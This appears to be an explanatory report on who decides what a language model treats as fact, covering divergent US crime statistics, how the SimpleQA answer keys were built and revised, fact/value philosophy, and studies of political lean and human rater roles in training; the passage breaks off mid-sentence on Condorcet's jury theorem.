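# Who decides what an AI model treats as fact: authority, disclosure, audit and public legitimacy

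## How does a developer's choice of sources become what a model treats as fact?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on an enormous body of writing, then adjust them until they answer questions and follow instructions the way the companies want. People now ask such models about medicine, history, law and public affairs, and expect correct answers. Prediction alone does not ensure correct answers, because a common error can be as likely a continuation as the truth. To measure or improve a model's accuracy, a developer has to compare its answers with a reference, such as an encyclopaedia, an official statistic, an expert's verdict or the agreement of several paid workers.

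Researchers call the answers or labels they use to train or score a model its ground truth. In this report, a fact anchor is a source, label, expert judgement or rule that a developer treats as settling whether an output is correct. The phrase is not an established technical term. If a developer decides that Wikipedia settles dates of birth, Wikipedia is the fact anchor, and the list of dates copied from it is the ground truth.

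*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), requires Wikipedia documents to explicitly support every answer in its test of remembered knowledge. The designers reasoned that models have probably seen Wikipedia in training, so a wrong answer points to poor recall rather than missing material. This reason concerns measurement rather than Wikipedia's authority, but the test still uses Wikipedia to decide which answers are correct.

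### One question, several official answers

The US Department of Justice runs two programmes that measure crime, and either could be used to answer the question "Did US violent crime rise between 2020 and 2023?" The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects counts of the crimes that police agencies record. The department's Bureau of Justice Statistics sponsors the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), whose interviewers ask about 240,000 people a year what crimes they have suffered, including crimes they did not report to the police.

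Violent crime in the United States rose between 2020 and 2023 according to survey data, but fell according to the FBI's count of recorded crime. *Criminal Victimization, 2023* (Tapp and Coen, 2024) puts the survey rate at 16.4 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older in 2020 and 22.5 in 2023. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Crime in the Nation, 2023* (2024) gives 363.8 violent crimes per 100,000 inhabitants for 2023, or about 3.6 per 1,000. For 2020, *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) reports an FBI rate of 3.8 per 1,000, excluding homicide. Including homicide would raise the 2020 figure, so the recorded rate fell by roughly 4 percent or a little more.

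A joint estimate by the Bureau of Justice Statistics and the FBI, also based on police reports, shows almost no change. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) puts it at 3.8 per 1,000 in 2020 and 3.9 in 2023, with overlapping margins of error. Police-based figures differ even for a single year. For 2023, the bureau's report on crime known to law enforcement gives 387.8 violent offences per 100,000 people, while the FBI gives 363.8.

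| Fact anchor (rates per 1,000 people) | 2020 | 2023 | Answer that a grader would mark correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI count of recorded violent crime | 3.8 (without homicide) | 3.6 | No, it fell slightly |
| Joint estimate by the bureau and the FBI | 3.8 | 3.9 | No, it barely changed |
| NCVS, all violent crime | 16.4 | 22.5 | Yes, by 37 percent |
| NCVS, without simple assault | 5.6 | 8.7 | Yes, by more than half |
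| NCVS, without simple assault, reported to police | 2.8 | 4.4 | Yes, by more than half |

Unreported crime, the easiest explanation, cannot explain the whole gap, because the last row shows that the survey's rate also rises when it includes only incidents that victims say the police heard about. Lauritsen and Lopez list other causes. The survey misses homeless people, people in institutions and children under 12, and it records crimes by the year of the interview rather than the year they happened. In 2021 the FBI stopped accepting data in an older format, and the share of the population that reporting agencies covered dropped from about 95 percent to about 65 percent before recovering to 94 percent by 2023. The pandemic also disrupted the interviews. Jeff Asher, a crime analyst, calls 2020 and 2021 "particularly challenging years to survey".

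Those are also the survey's two low years, so the size of the rise depends heavily on the starting year. Tapp and Coen find no statistically significant difference between the 2023 rate and the 2019 rate of 21.0. In *Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down?*, Rosenfeld and Lauritsen (2023) concluded that the divergence between the survey and police records left the direction of change in 2022 uncertain. A careful answer about 2020 to 2023 should include the measure used, because the survey shows a clear rise from an unusually low start, while police records show little change or a small fall.

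### Where the choice enters

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of web pages, books and other documents. The developer's data teams pick the collections, filter out pages they consider poor and decide which ones to repeat. If news stories about the FBI's annual release outnumber pages about the victim survey, the model will more readily produce the FBI's answer because that wording follows the question more often in the training text. This can happen even if no one on the data teams has a view about crime statistics.

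Post-training, the stage that comes next, shapes how the model answers. Raters, the people whom developers pay to write, rank or label outputs, compose example answers for the model to imitate. An example that cites the FBI on violent crime may teach a habit that extends to questions about burglary. Raters also compare rival answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and from these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in the raters' place during further training. Suppose that a rater checks the crime question with a quick search and trusts the top result. The reward model picks up the preference for that answer, and no trace of the search survives in it. (What such a rating expresses, knowledge or taste or obedience to the instructions, is a dispute of its own.)

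An automated grader is a model that compares an output with an explicit standard, either a written reference answer or a list of criteria. Developers can use it to test models and to reward them in training. If the reference answer is "No, it fell", every output that reports a rise loses marks.

Other choices take effect only once the model is in use. With retrieval, the system fetches documents while answering and bases its answer on them, so the ranking of search results determines whether the FBI's summary or the survey's tables reach the model. A developer can also use the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, to tell it to use FBI figures for crime.

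| Point of entry | Who typically decides | Can outsiders see the choice? | How can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The developer's data teams, and publishers who block crawlers | Rarely in any detail | By retraining, or by partial correction in later stages |
| Example answers | Staff who write the instructions, raters who write the answers | Seldom | By further training on new examples |
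| Ratings and reward model | Staff who write the guidelines, raters who apply them | Hardly at all; the rater's own source may leave no record | By collecting new ratings and training again |
| Automated grader | Whoever compiles the reference answers and the grading instructions | Yes for public benchmarks, seldom for private training sets | By editing the key; the model changes only with more training |
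| Retrieval and ranking | The developer, a search provider or the business that deploys the model | Partly, where answers show citations | By changing the index or the ranking, with immediate effect |
| System prompt | The developer or the deploying business | Only if someone publishes or extracts it | By editing the text, with immediate effect |

A developer can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, and outsiders may never notice. A preference learned in pretraining isn't stored in an identifiable line of text, so it is hard to remove or trace to a person.

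### How people make an answer key

Answer keys are easier to follow because OpenAI documented in detail how it made one. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A trainer (OpenAI's word for a rater) wrote each question and its answer and linked to a supporting web page. The question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models had to be wrong. A second trainer then answered it without seeing the original answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' links led to at least two different websites.

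Wikipedia became the main source because trainers kept choosing it, though the published criteria do not require it. It is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, roughly four in five. Fandom, which hosts encyclopaedias written by fans, comes next with 410. Requiring two websites catches a mistake on one of them, but not an error that one site has copied from the other.

To estimate how many errors remained, OpenAI gave 1,000 randomly chosen questions to another trainer. The automated grader marked 56 of the new answers wrong, and the researchers read all 56. The grader had erred in 15 cases, and in 13 the trainer had answered incompletely or contradicted the cited source. In the remaining 28, the question or the answer key was at fault, which gave an estimated error rate of about 3 percent. Some of these questions were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance meant driving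 or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

The key also needs a scoring rule. A grader built on ChatGPT marks each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The headline score F is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the share correct overall and *a* the share attempted, F = 2*c*/(1 + *a*). An extra guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right exceeds F/2, so a model that scores 50 percent gains by guessing whenever it has more than a one-in-four chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the score can favour guessing. They describe an alternative that deducts points for wrong answers, but someone has to choose the size of the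 deduction, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's revision of the SimpleQA answer key, cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. It removed 1,231 questions because they shared a source page with another question and 431 because they were near-duplicates; the original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. It removed another 809 because they relied on websites whose publishers had adopted controls on AI companies' use of their pages, and 637 to balance topics and types of answer.

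Haas and colleagues looked for conflicts between sources only after these earlier cuts. They removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, about 12 percent, as ambiguous or impossible to reconcile, and corrected others where they could. That share is four times OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures are not comparable because most of the earlier cuts deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong. A model may be marked wrong because the answer key is faulty, so those cuts could have kept more of the faulty questions.

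The old grading instructions required numeric answers to match the reference to the last significant figure. The new key allows a margin of about 1 percent either way for medium-sized quantities, about 5 percent for very large ones, and none for small counts. An answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers, against a reference of 8,282, now counts as correct. Rewriting the numeric answers raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 with no change to the model. The team then removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, and the score fell to 55.6. Google's own model ranks first after the revision, but it also ranked first before, which gives less reason to suspect that the changes favored it.

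Both keys test memory on short questions. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools such as web search, scores came close to perfect, so for such questions, search results can largely replace what the model learned in training. Models also don't reliably repeat their correct short answers in longer writing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 16 models on 600 queries and found systematic mismatches. For example, a model may give Einstein's date of birth when asked for it but fail to give the same date in an account of his life.

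### What a grader would need in order to accept both crime series

The crime question would probably not get into either benchmark. It lacks the single indisputable answer that OpenAI required, and Haas and colleagues removed questions on which sources pointed to more than one answer. Even a narrower question, "What was the US violent crime rate in 2023?", could be excluded. The FBI's 363.8 and the bureau's 387.8 differ by more than 6 percent, and the Google team discarded numeric questions whose sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5 percent. This filtering makes the answer key less ambiguous, but it also means that a high score measures performance on questions where the sources agree and is little evidence of performance on those where the choice of anchor matters most.

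Suppose someone included the crime question anyway, with "No, it fell" as the reference answer. A model that replied "Police records show a small fall, the victim survey a clear rise" would be giving the most informative reply available. Under OpenAI's original definitions, that reply could be marked "incorrect", because any contradiction of the reference counts as an error, even when hedged. Under the revised instructions, it would probably count as "not attempted", because it gives two answers without committing to either. That rule is meant to stop models from listing guesses until one fits, but it doesn't distinguish such a list from an accurate report of a disagreement.

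A grader that accepted both series would need a longer reference answer. The answer would have to name each measure and its direction, so that "the survey shows a fall" still counts as wrong. It would also have to specify which offences count, because including simple assault changes the size of the rise, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics points out that the survey includes threatened rape while the police data do not. It would need a date for the data, because the FBI revises its figures and, according to Lauritsen and Lopez, did so without explanation in 2024. It would also need a threshold below which a change counts as no change. Whoever writes the answer would still have to decide how to grade a bare "yes", which matches one official series and leaves out the other. Partial credit seems sensible, but the choice can't be settled from the statistics alone.

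### Constructed, but not arbitrary

Florian Jaton, a scholar who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, argues in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that people deliberately build both the input data an algorithm should process and the output targets it should produce. In his view, the datasets and the algorithms that depend on them are "limited and arbitrary" and reflect the teams that made them.

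In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) explain that a ground truth depends on decisions about what to observe, which features to record, which categories to allow and who assigns them. Different decisions would yield a different ground truth for the same task. For example, a model that sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74 percent accuracy. When its makers merged the labels into 5 broader types, a newly trained model reached 92 percent. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. In another case, the compiler of a much-used mushroom dataset labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous" and kept no record of which ones they were. Högberg and colleagues conclude that a model is reliable only relative to the setting in which people built its ground truth, which they call situated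 reliability. They ask researchers to document the decisions behind a ground truth and to test models against several ground truths.

The cases support that conclusion, but they don't show that the labels are "arbitrary". A label could have been different if people had made other choices, but we can't tell from this whether it is true. Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve on a particular day, so if two websites give different dates, at least one is wrong, and a service record could show which. A field guide that listed a deadly mushroom as edible would be much worse than one that listed it as poisonous, even though both would be the product of human choices.

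Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that existing datasets are the best representations of natural facts. They reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. This shows that the alternative would have been different, but not whether it would have been as good. They must themselves assume that some ground truths are better than others, since they promise that closer attention to context will make them "better, sharper, more useful". The history of SimpleQA supports this assumption, because its revisers found and corrected answers that were mistaken by any reasonable standard.

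The argument is strongest when the choice is about which quantity to measure. The FBI counts crime that the police record, and the victim survey counts crime that people say they have suffered, so both can be right. The argument is weaker for the two police-based figures for 2023, which estimate nearly the same quantity by different methods, because statisticians can ask which method errs less. Opinion polls measure beliefs about crime. Lauritsen and Lopez note that about half of Americans believed crime was elevated in 2023 and 2024. Pollsters construct such results as carefully as anyone, but a grader would be wrong to accept one as a crime rate.

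Using several ground truths can therefore test how much a given anchor matters. A developer could score the same answers against each row of the crime table and see where the verdict changes. The verdict changes for the crime question, whereas an answer about the capital of France would get the same verdict from every source. More careful counting will not entirely remove the difference, because the choice between recorded crime and experienced crime depends partly on what the person asking wants to know and why.

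## Can choices of fact be separated from choices of value?

A simple division of labour would have experts settle the facts and the public settle the values. The US National Research Council, a body that advised the federal government on science, recommended something close to this in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It told agencies to keep the scientific assessment of a hazard distinct from the decision about what to do. Applied to language models, the division would put doctors and statisticians in charge of the answer keys, and someone with a public mandate would decide how a model handles abortion or taxes. (Who could claim such a mandate is a matter for democratic theory.)

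Separating choices of fact from choices of value is attractive because a vote can't change the boiling point of water, and a doctorate in criminology doesn't give anyone extra authority over how harshly to punish. But the council's committee already recognized that when the evidence is insufficient, assessors must choose among several defensible assumptions, and it accepted that policy can influence that choice.

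### Four questions about the death penalty

The division also requires people to agree on which questions are factual. The death penalty raises questions of each kind that a developer has to sort.

| Question | Kind | What evidence can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Texas have the death penalty? | Settled fact | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Does the death penalty deter murder? | Fact with conflicting evidence | The whole answer in principle, but not yet | How much evidence justifies a "yes" or a "no" |
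| Is lethal injection cruel? | Fact stated in a value-laden word | What prisoners feel, and for how long | How much suffering makes a method cruel |
| Should states abolish the death penalty? | Value judgement | The likely effects of abolition | How to weigh those effects against justice and mercy |

Experts can answer the Texas question without consulting the public. On deterrence, the National Research Council concluded in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) that the research did not show whether executions raise murder rates, lower them or leave them unchanged. A model that says executions do or do not deter murder therefore claims more than the evidence supports. A developer can avoid this by having the model report the council's conclusion, since what the council concluded is a settled fact. But the developer has then chosen the council as the authority, and someone who trusts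 a different review may object.

The word "cruel" both describes and condemns. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used it to argue that some concepts cannot be divided into a neutral description and a separate judgement. R. M. Hare, an earlier philosopher, thought they could, because a speaker can describe what happens to the prisoner and then separately condemn it. Hare's approach is more useful for a grader, which can check a claim about how long prisoners remain conscious without judging whether their treatment is cruel. It doesn't help when the user asks for a yes or no on whether the treatment is cruel, because the model then needs a definition of cruelty, which medical knowledge alone can't provide. "Safe", "extremist" and "qualified" raise the same problem in more ordinary questions.

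Even the question about abolition has factual parts. Someone who supports executions only because they believe executions save lives has a reason to reconsider after reading the council's report, whereas someone who thinks murderers deserve to die does not. The public needs the experts' findings to settle the value question well, and which findings matter to people depends on their values.

### How much evidence is enough

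Philosophers have long argued that values enter even into questions that seem to be for experts alone, such as the deterrence question. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of error in going beyond the evidence.

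A short calculation makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Let *b* be the benefit of asserting it if it is true, and *c* the cost of asserting it if it is false, both compared with withholding it. Asserting the claim has an expected value of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. That is greater than zero, and asserting beats withholding, when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Suppose the evidence makes it 95 percent likely that two medicines are safe to take together. A pharmacy student asks about them while revising. A wrong answer would harm the student about as much as a right one would help, so *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 50 percent, and the model should say that the combination is safe. A patient who is about to swallow both asks the same question. A false assurance could now do 50 times as much harm as a true one would do good, so *b* = 1 and *c* = 50. The threshold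 rises to 50/51, or about 98 percent, and the model should withhold the assurance even though the evidence is the same. A false warning of contaminated water may do much less harm than a true one would do good, so a 2 percent chance of contamination could justify a warning.

A chatbot often can't tell the student from the patient, so its developer has to choose a threshold that suits neither perfectly, or train the model to ask. Benchmarks contain such thresholds too. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for an abstention, and deducts *k* points for a wrong answer, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). A deduction of one point sets the threshold at 50 percent, and a deduction of nine points sets it at 90 percent. The deduction that the SimpleQA paper calls "somewhat arbitrary" is therefore a judgement about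 how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report a probability, leaving each person to weigh the consequences of a mistake for themselves. The model would give the student and the patient the same estimate, a 95 percent chance that the combination is safe, and they would act on it differently.

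Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports 95 percent has already accepted that the evidence supports that figure. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) strengthens the objection with laboratory studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Pathologists who call the borderline slides cancerous risk raising a false alarm, but if they call them healthy, they risk missing a real danger. Any probability that someone later calculates from the slides depends on how the pathologists classified the borderline ones.

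Jeffrey's reply still removes much of the problem. Reporting a probability leaves the reader to do most of the weighing of the consequences of error, and pathologists can publish their borderline cases so that others can recount them. Developers have more trouble using probabilities as he advised. A rater who must mark an answer "correct" or "incorrect" cannot record that it is 95 percent likely to be correct, and a patient gains little from a model's percentage unless the model's percentages are reliable.

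In the inductive risk argument, the consequences of an error affect whether to assert a claim, but not whether it is true. Douglas made this distinction in a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), where she argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. A developer could still slant a model without having it state anything false, by requiring 95 percent certainty for claims that embarrass one party and 60 percent for claims that embarrass the other. Someone checking the answers one at a time could easily miss the slant.

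### The reward models that leaned left

If facts and values could be fully separated, training a model to prefer true statements should not affect its politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that were small even by 2024 standards. Earlier research had found that models tend to move left during post-training, but that training usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so nobody could tell which was responsible. Fulay and colleagues isolated truthfulness by training reward models only on pairs of true and false answers.

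The researchers trained reward models on four datasets, using three sizes of Pythia, an open family of models. They ran each of the 12 combinations five times. FEVER contains claims based on Wikipedia, SciQ contains science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to draw false answers from models. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth dataset, a set of 4,000 plain truths and falsehoods. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

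In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. In a regression across all 12, conservative statements scored 0.05 reward points below liberal ones before adjusting for topic. After the adjustment, liberal statements led by 0.23 points on labor unions and 0.11 on renewable energy. Conservative statements led by 0.15 on the death penalty, 0.03 on taxation, and less than 0.03 on education, higher education and healthcare. Reward points have no natural unit, so these figures can't predict how a chatbot trained on such scores would answer.

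To rule out political training data as the cause of the lean, Fulay and colleagues searched for political content, found it in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other datasets, and removed it before training the models that produced these results. They also tested whether style could be the cause, since a reward model could learn to penalize the word "not" if false statements and right-leaning statements both used it more often. They trained a much simpler model that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the statements by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style is the most likely explanation for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results were not clearly related to those of the larger models.

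Two other explanations remain possible. In one of the published pairs, the left-leaning statement says that investment in clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one says that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. Each mixes an empirical claim with an attitude, and the first is more cheerful. A reward model could score it higher for its tone, and a count of short word sequences might not detect that. The experiment also had no comparison group of models trained in the same way for a purpose other than truth. This gap matters more because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that further training changed models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that the political content of the training data made no systematic difference. Some of the lean may therefore come from further training itself, whatever its purpose.

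No one appears to have directly replicated this finding on newer models. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) collects many studies that find a left lean in models' outputs, along with some that find right-leaning stances on particular topics. Those studies measure models' political lean after training, so they can't confirm that training for truth caused it. Separate tests are needed to find out whether deployed chatbots make more factual errors in one party's favour.

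A successful replication also wouldn't show that the left is correct more often, because many of the statements concern what people should do, and a higher score doesn't make such a statement true. Still, a developer who trains only on uncontroversial facts can't assume that the model's politics will stay the same, and has to measure them.

### When training moves a stance

More recent experiments measure models' stances directly, without assessing whether their answers are true. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) through post-training. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of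 these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

The example answers used in training had a large and early effect on a model's stance. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised its support for immigration by 0.15 and barely raised its neutrality. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the shifts in stance were a by-product.

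Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the next stage, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changes stances very little. But on climate action, two of the three training methods they compared raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. They are more convincing about why this stage often has little effect. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers tend to take similar stances and differ mainly in style. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs with opposing stances and rewarded support, the result depended on the method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from the pairs, moved the model 0.53 towards support for immigration. A method that uses a separate reward model and penalises departures from the earlier model left support unchanged.

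The balance of opinions in the training data also affects the opinions a model expresses. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups give different answers, such as Democrats and Republicans or graduates and people with less schooling. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, using five sequences of training methods. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance by 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the groups. With an exaggeration of 12 points, a model trained on a 70–30 mixture would give answers split 82–18. Having the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration. On questions that the training had not covered, the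 models moved in the same direction, but usually by less than the mixture would suggest.

Some of these preferences were hard to undo. A second round of imitation training on a roughly balanced mixture of answers brought every starting model back to the midpoint. But with DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and correcting a strongly partisan model took a clear majority of opposing answers. A developer who discovers a lean late therefore can't count on balanced data to remove it.

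Liu and colleagues also had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary sets, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the partisan models' preferences in every combination tested, even though no question asked for an opinion. This suggests another possible source of the lean that Fulay and colleagues found with statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. This can't explain the lean on the other three datasets, because people wrote those statements.

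A system prompt can influence a model's output more than training does. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil 15 traits, including honesty, empathy and fairness, in eight versions of three model families. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) training, a system prompt, or both, then asked the models to write about 212 political issues. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, the intended trait appeared in 2.7 percent of outputs before DPO training, 3.9 percent after it, 53.8 percent with the system prompt alone and 56.4 percent with both. Versions without earlier post-training did not follow the system prompt unless they had also received DPO training. Another model identified the traits, and human checkers sometimes disagreed with it. They found empathy in only 38 percent of the examples it had selected for that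 trait.

Instilling one trait also changed others. All 15 traits made the models more validating towards users, and training for honesty or empathy made them refuse more harmful requests. Arora and colleagues come closest of the three teams to measuring truth, because they ran TruthfulQA before and after training. Averaged over the 15 traits, the change in score ranged from a loss of 5.6 points in one model to a gain of 4.2 in another. But TruthfulQA covers general misconceptions, and the team did not check whether the political writing contained more false claims.

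The other two experiments could not have detected a change in accuracy. Bhatia and colleagues filtered out purely factual questions, such as the current rate of immigration, and Liu and colleagues scored answers by how often they matched a group's majority. So none of the three experiments shows whether changing a model's stance also distorts its factual answers. A direct test would train one copy of a model to favour abolishing the death penalty and another to favour keeping it, then ask both what the National Research Council concluded about deterrence.

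## Whose judgement does a human rater's label carry?

A rater who picks the better of two answers can judge both facts and values in a single choice. Suppose one answer says that US violent crime fell between 2020 and 2023, the other says that it rose, and the rater prefers the first. She may know the FBI's figures, she may be following an instruction to prefer answers that match them, or the developer may have asked for her opinion as a member of the public. The reward model receives the same label in each case.

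Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto separates these cases in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training a language model on ratings. In Coyne's extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, so the designers would be irrational to ignore them. The raters' evidence may concern a fact, such as a safe dose, or a community's views, such as which words it finds offensive.

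In the authority model, raters get to decide because of who they are, regardless of what they know. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor has no such authority, but Coyne argues that a group could gain it if the designers chose its members at random or as a representative sample, and agreed to be bound by their decisions.

| Model | Choosing raters | Wording the question | Checking labels | Combining labels |
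|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to agree with the designers | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether raters agree with one another | One verdict, usually the majority's |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Expect disagreement, and don't penalise it | The percentage giving each answer |
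| Authority | A random or representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Expect disagreement, and don't penalise it | A fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

Some of these models can't be combined. A company can't claim that its raters speak for the public if it has removed those who disagreed with its staff. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, binds people partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

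Coyne recommends different raters for different questions. Designers can set a model's tone according to their taste, while experts should judge medication doses. He recommends the authority model for deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election, although he accepts that there is an objective answer. A representative panel could reasonably decide whether a chatbot should discuss the election, but its vote would not be evidence of who won. If the panel decided against discussing it, users would not get the correct answer to a settled question.

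### Two pipelines from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how they trained it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors as raters, screening candidates partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. The researchers also wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the raters.

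Raters got at least one fact from their instructions. In the final evaluations, an output was not supposed to state that Hillary Clinton had served time in prison, and if a user asked why she went to jail, a good output would reject the premise. The instructions were right about Clinton, but the published excerpt defines truthful outputs only as accurate and not misleading, and names no source for checking other claims. During training, raters had to put helpfulness above truthfulness, so a label from that stage doesn't show that the rater thought the preferred answer was true.

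Even a sensible instruction can make a model's answers worse. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility (honesty about the limits of one's knowledge). The finished model sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that the instruction had contributed but did not test this.

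Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest response, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The team selected raters for the variety and sophistication of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement. It later found that raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

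Coyne classes this as the evidence model, because the team hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But the labels were weak evidence about facts, because Bai and colleagues did not expect raters to check facts much, and the raters often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The crowd was also small, with roughly 20 people having produced about 80 percent of the data when the team chose which raters to keep.

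### How a pipeline can work against itself

Coyne describes three failures that come from mixing the models carelessly. The first is self-defeat, in which parts of a pipeline undermine one another. For instance, a developer that wants to learn a community's standards defeats its purpose by dropping raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds minor cases in both 2022 pipelines, though the Anthropic one is doubtful. He objects that Anthropic discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel, which would dilute their independent judgement, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

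Fragmentation occurs when the instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to apply. Some guess what the company wants, others use their own judgement, and the reward model is trained on the mixture. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This is a little unfair, because the instructions then define each word with examples. A better example is a later passage that tells raters to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites them to use their own taste.

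Misattribution means giving the public a false account of what raters contributed. Suppose a company removes every rater who disagrees with its staff about crime figures, then answers complaints by saying that independent experts approved its model's answers. The experts seem to share the blame for a decision that the company kept control of, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming that researchers, raters or customers were the right source of preferences. Other descriptions are less careful. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families and found that developers generally set the objectives themselves. Yet Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and 3.7 describe aligning the model with "human values", which suggests a much wider mandate.

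### When a majority is likely to be right

If raters supply evidence, a developer can ask several of them and accept the majority's answer. The mathematical case for this is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose 11 raters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has probability

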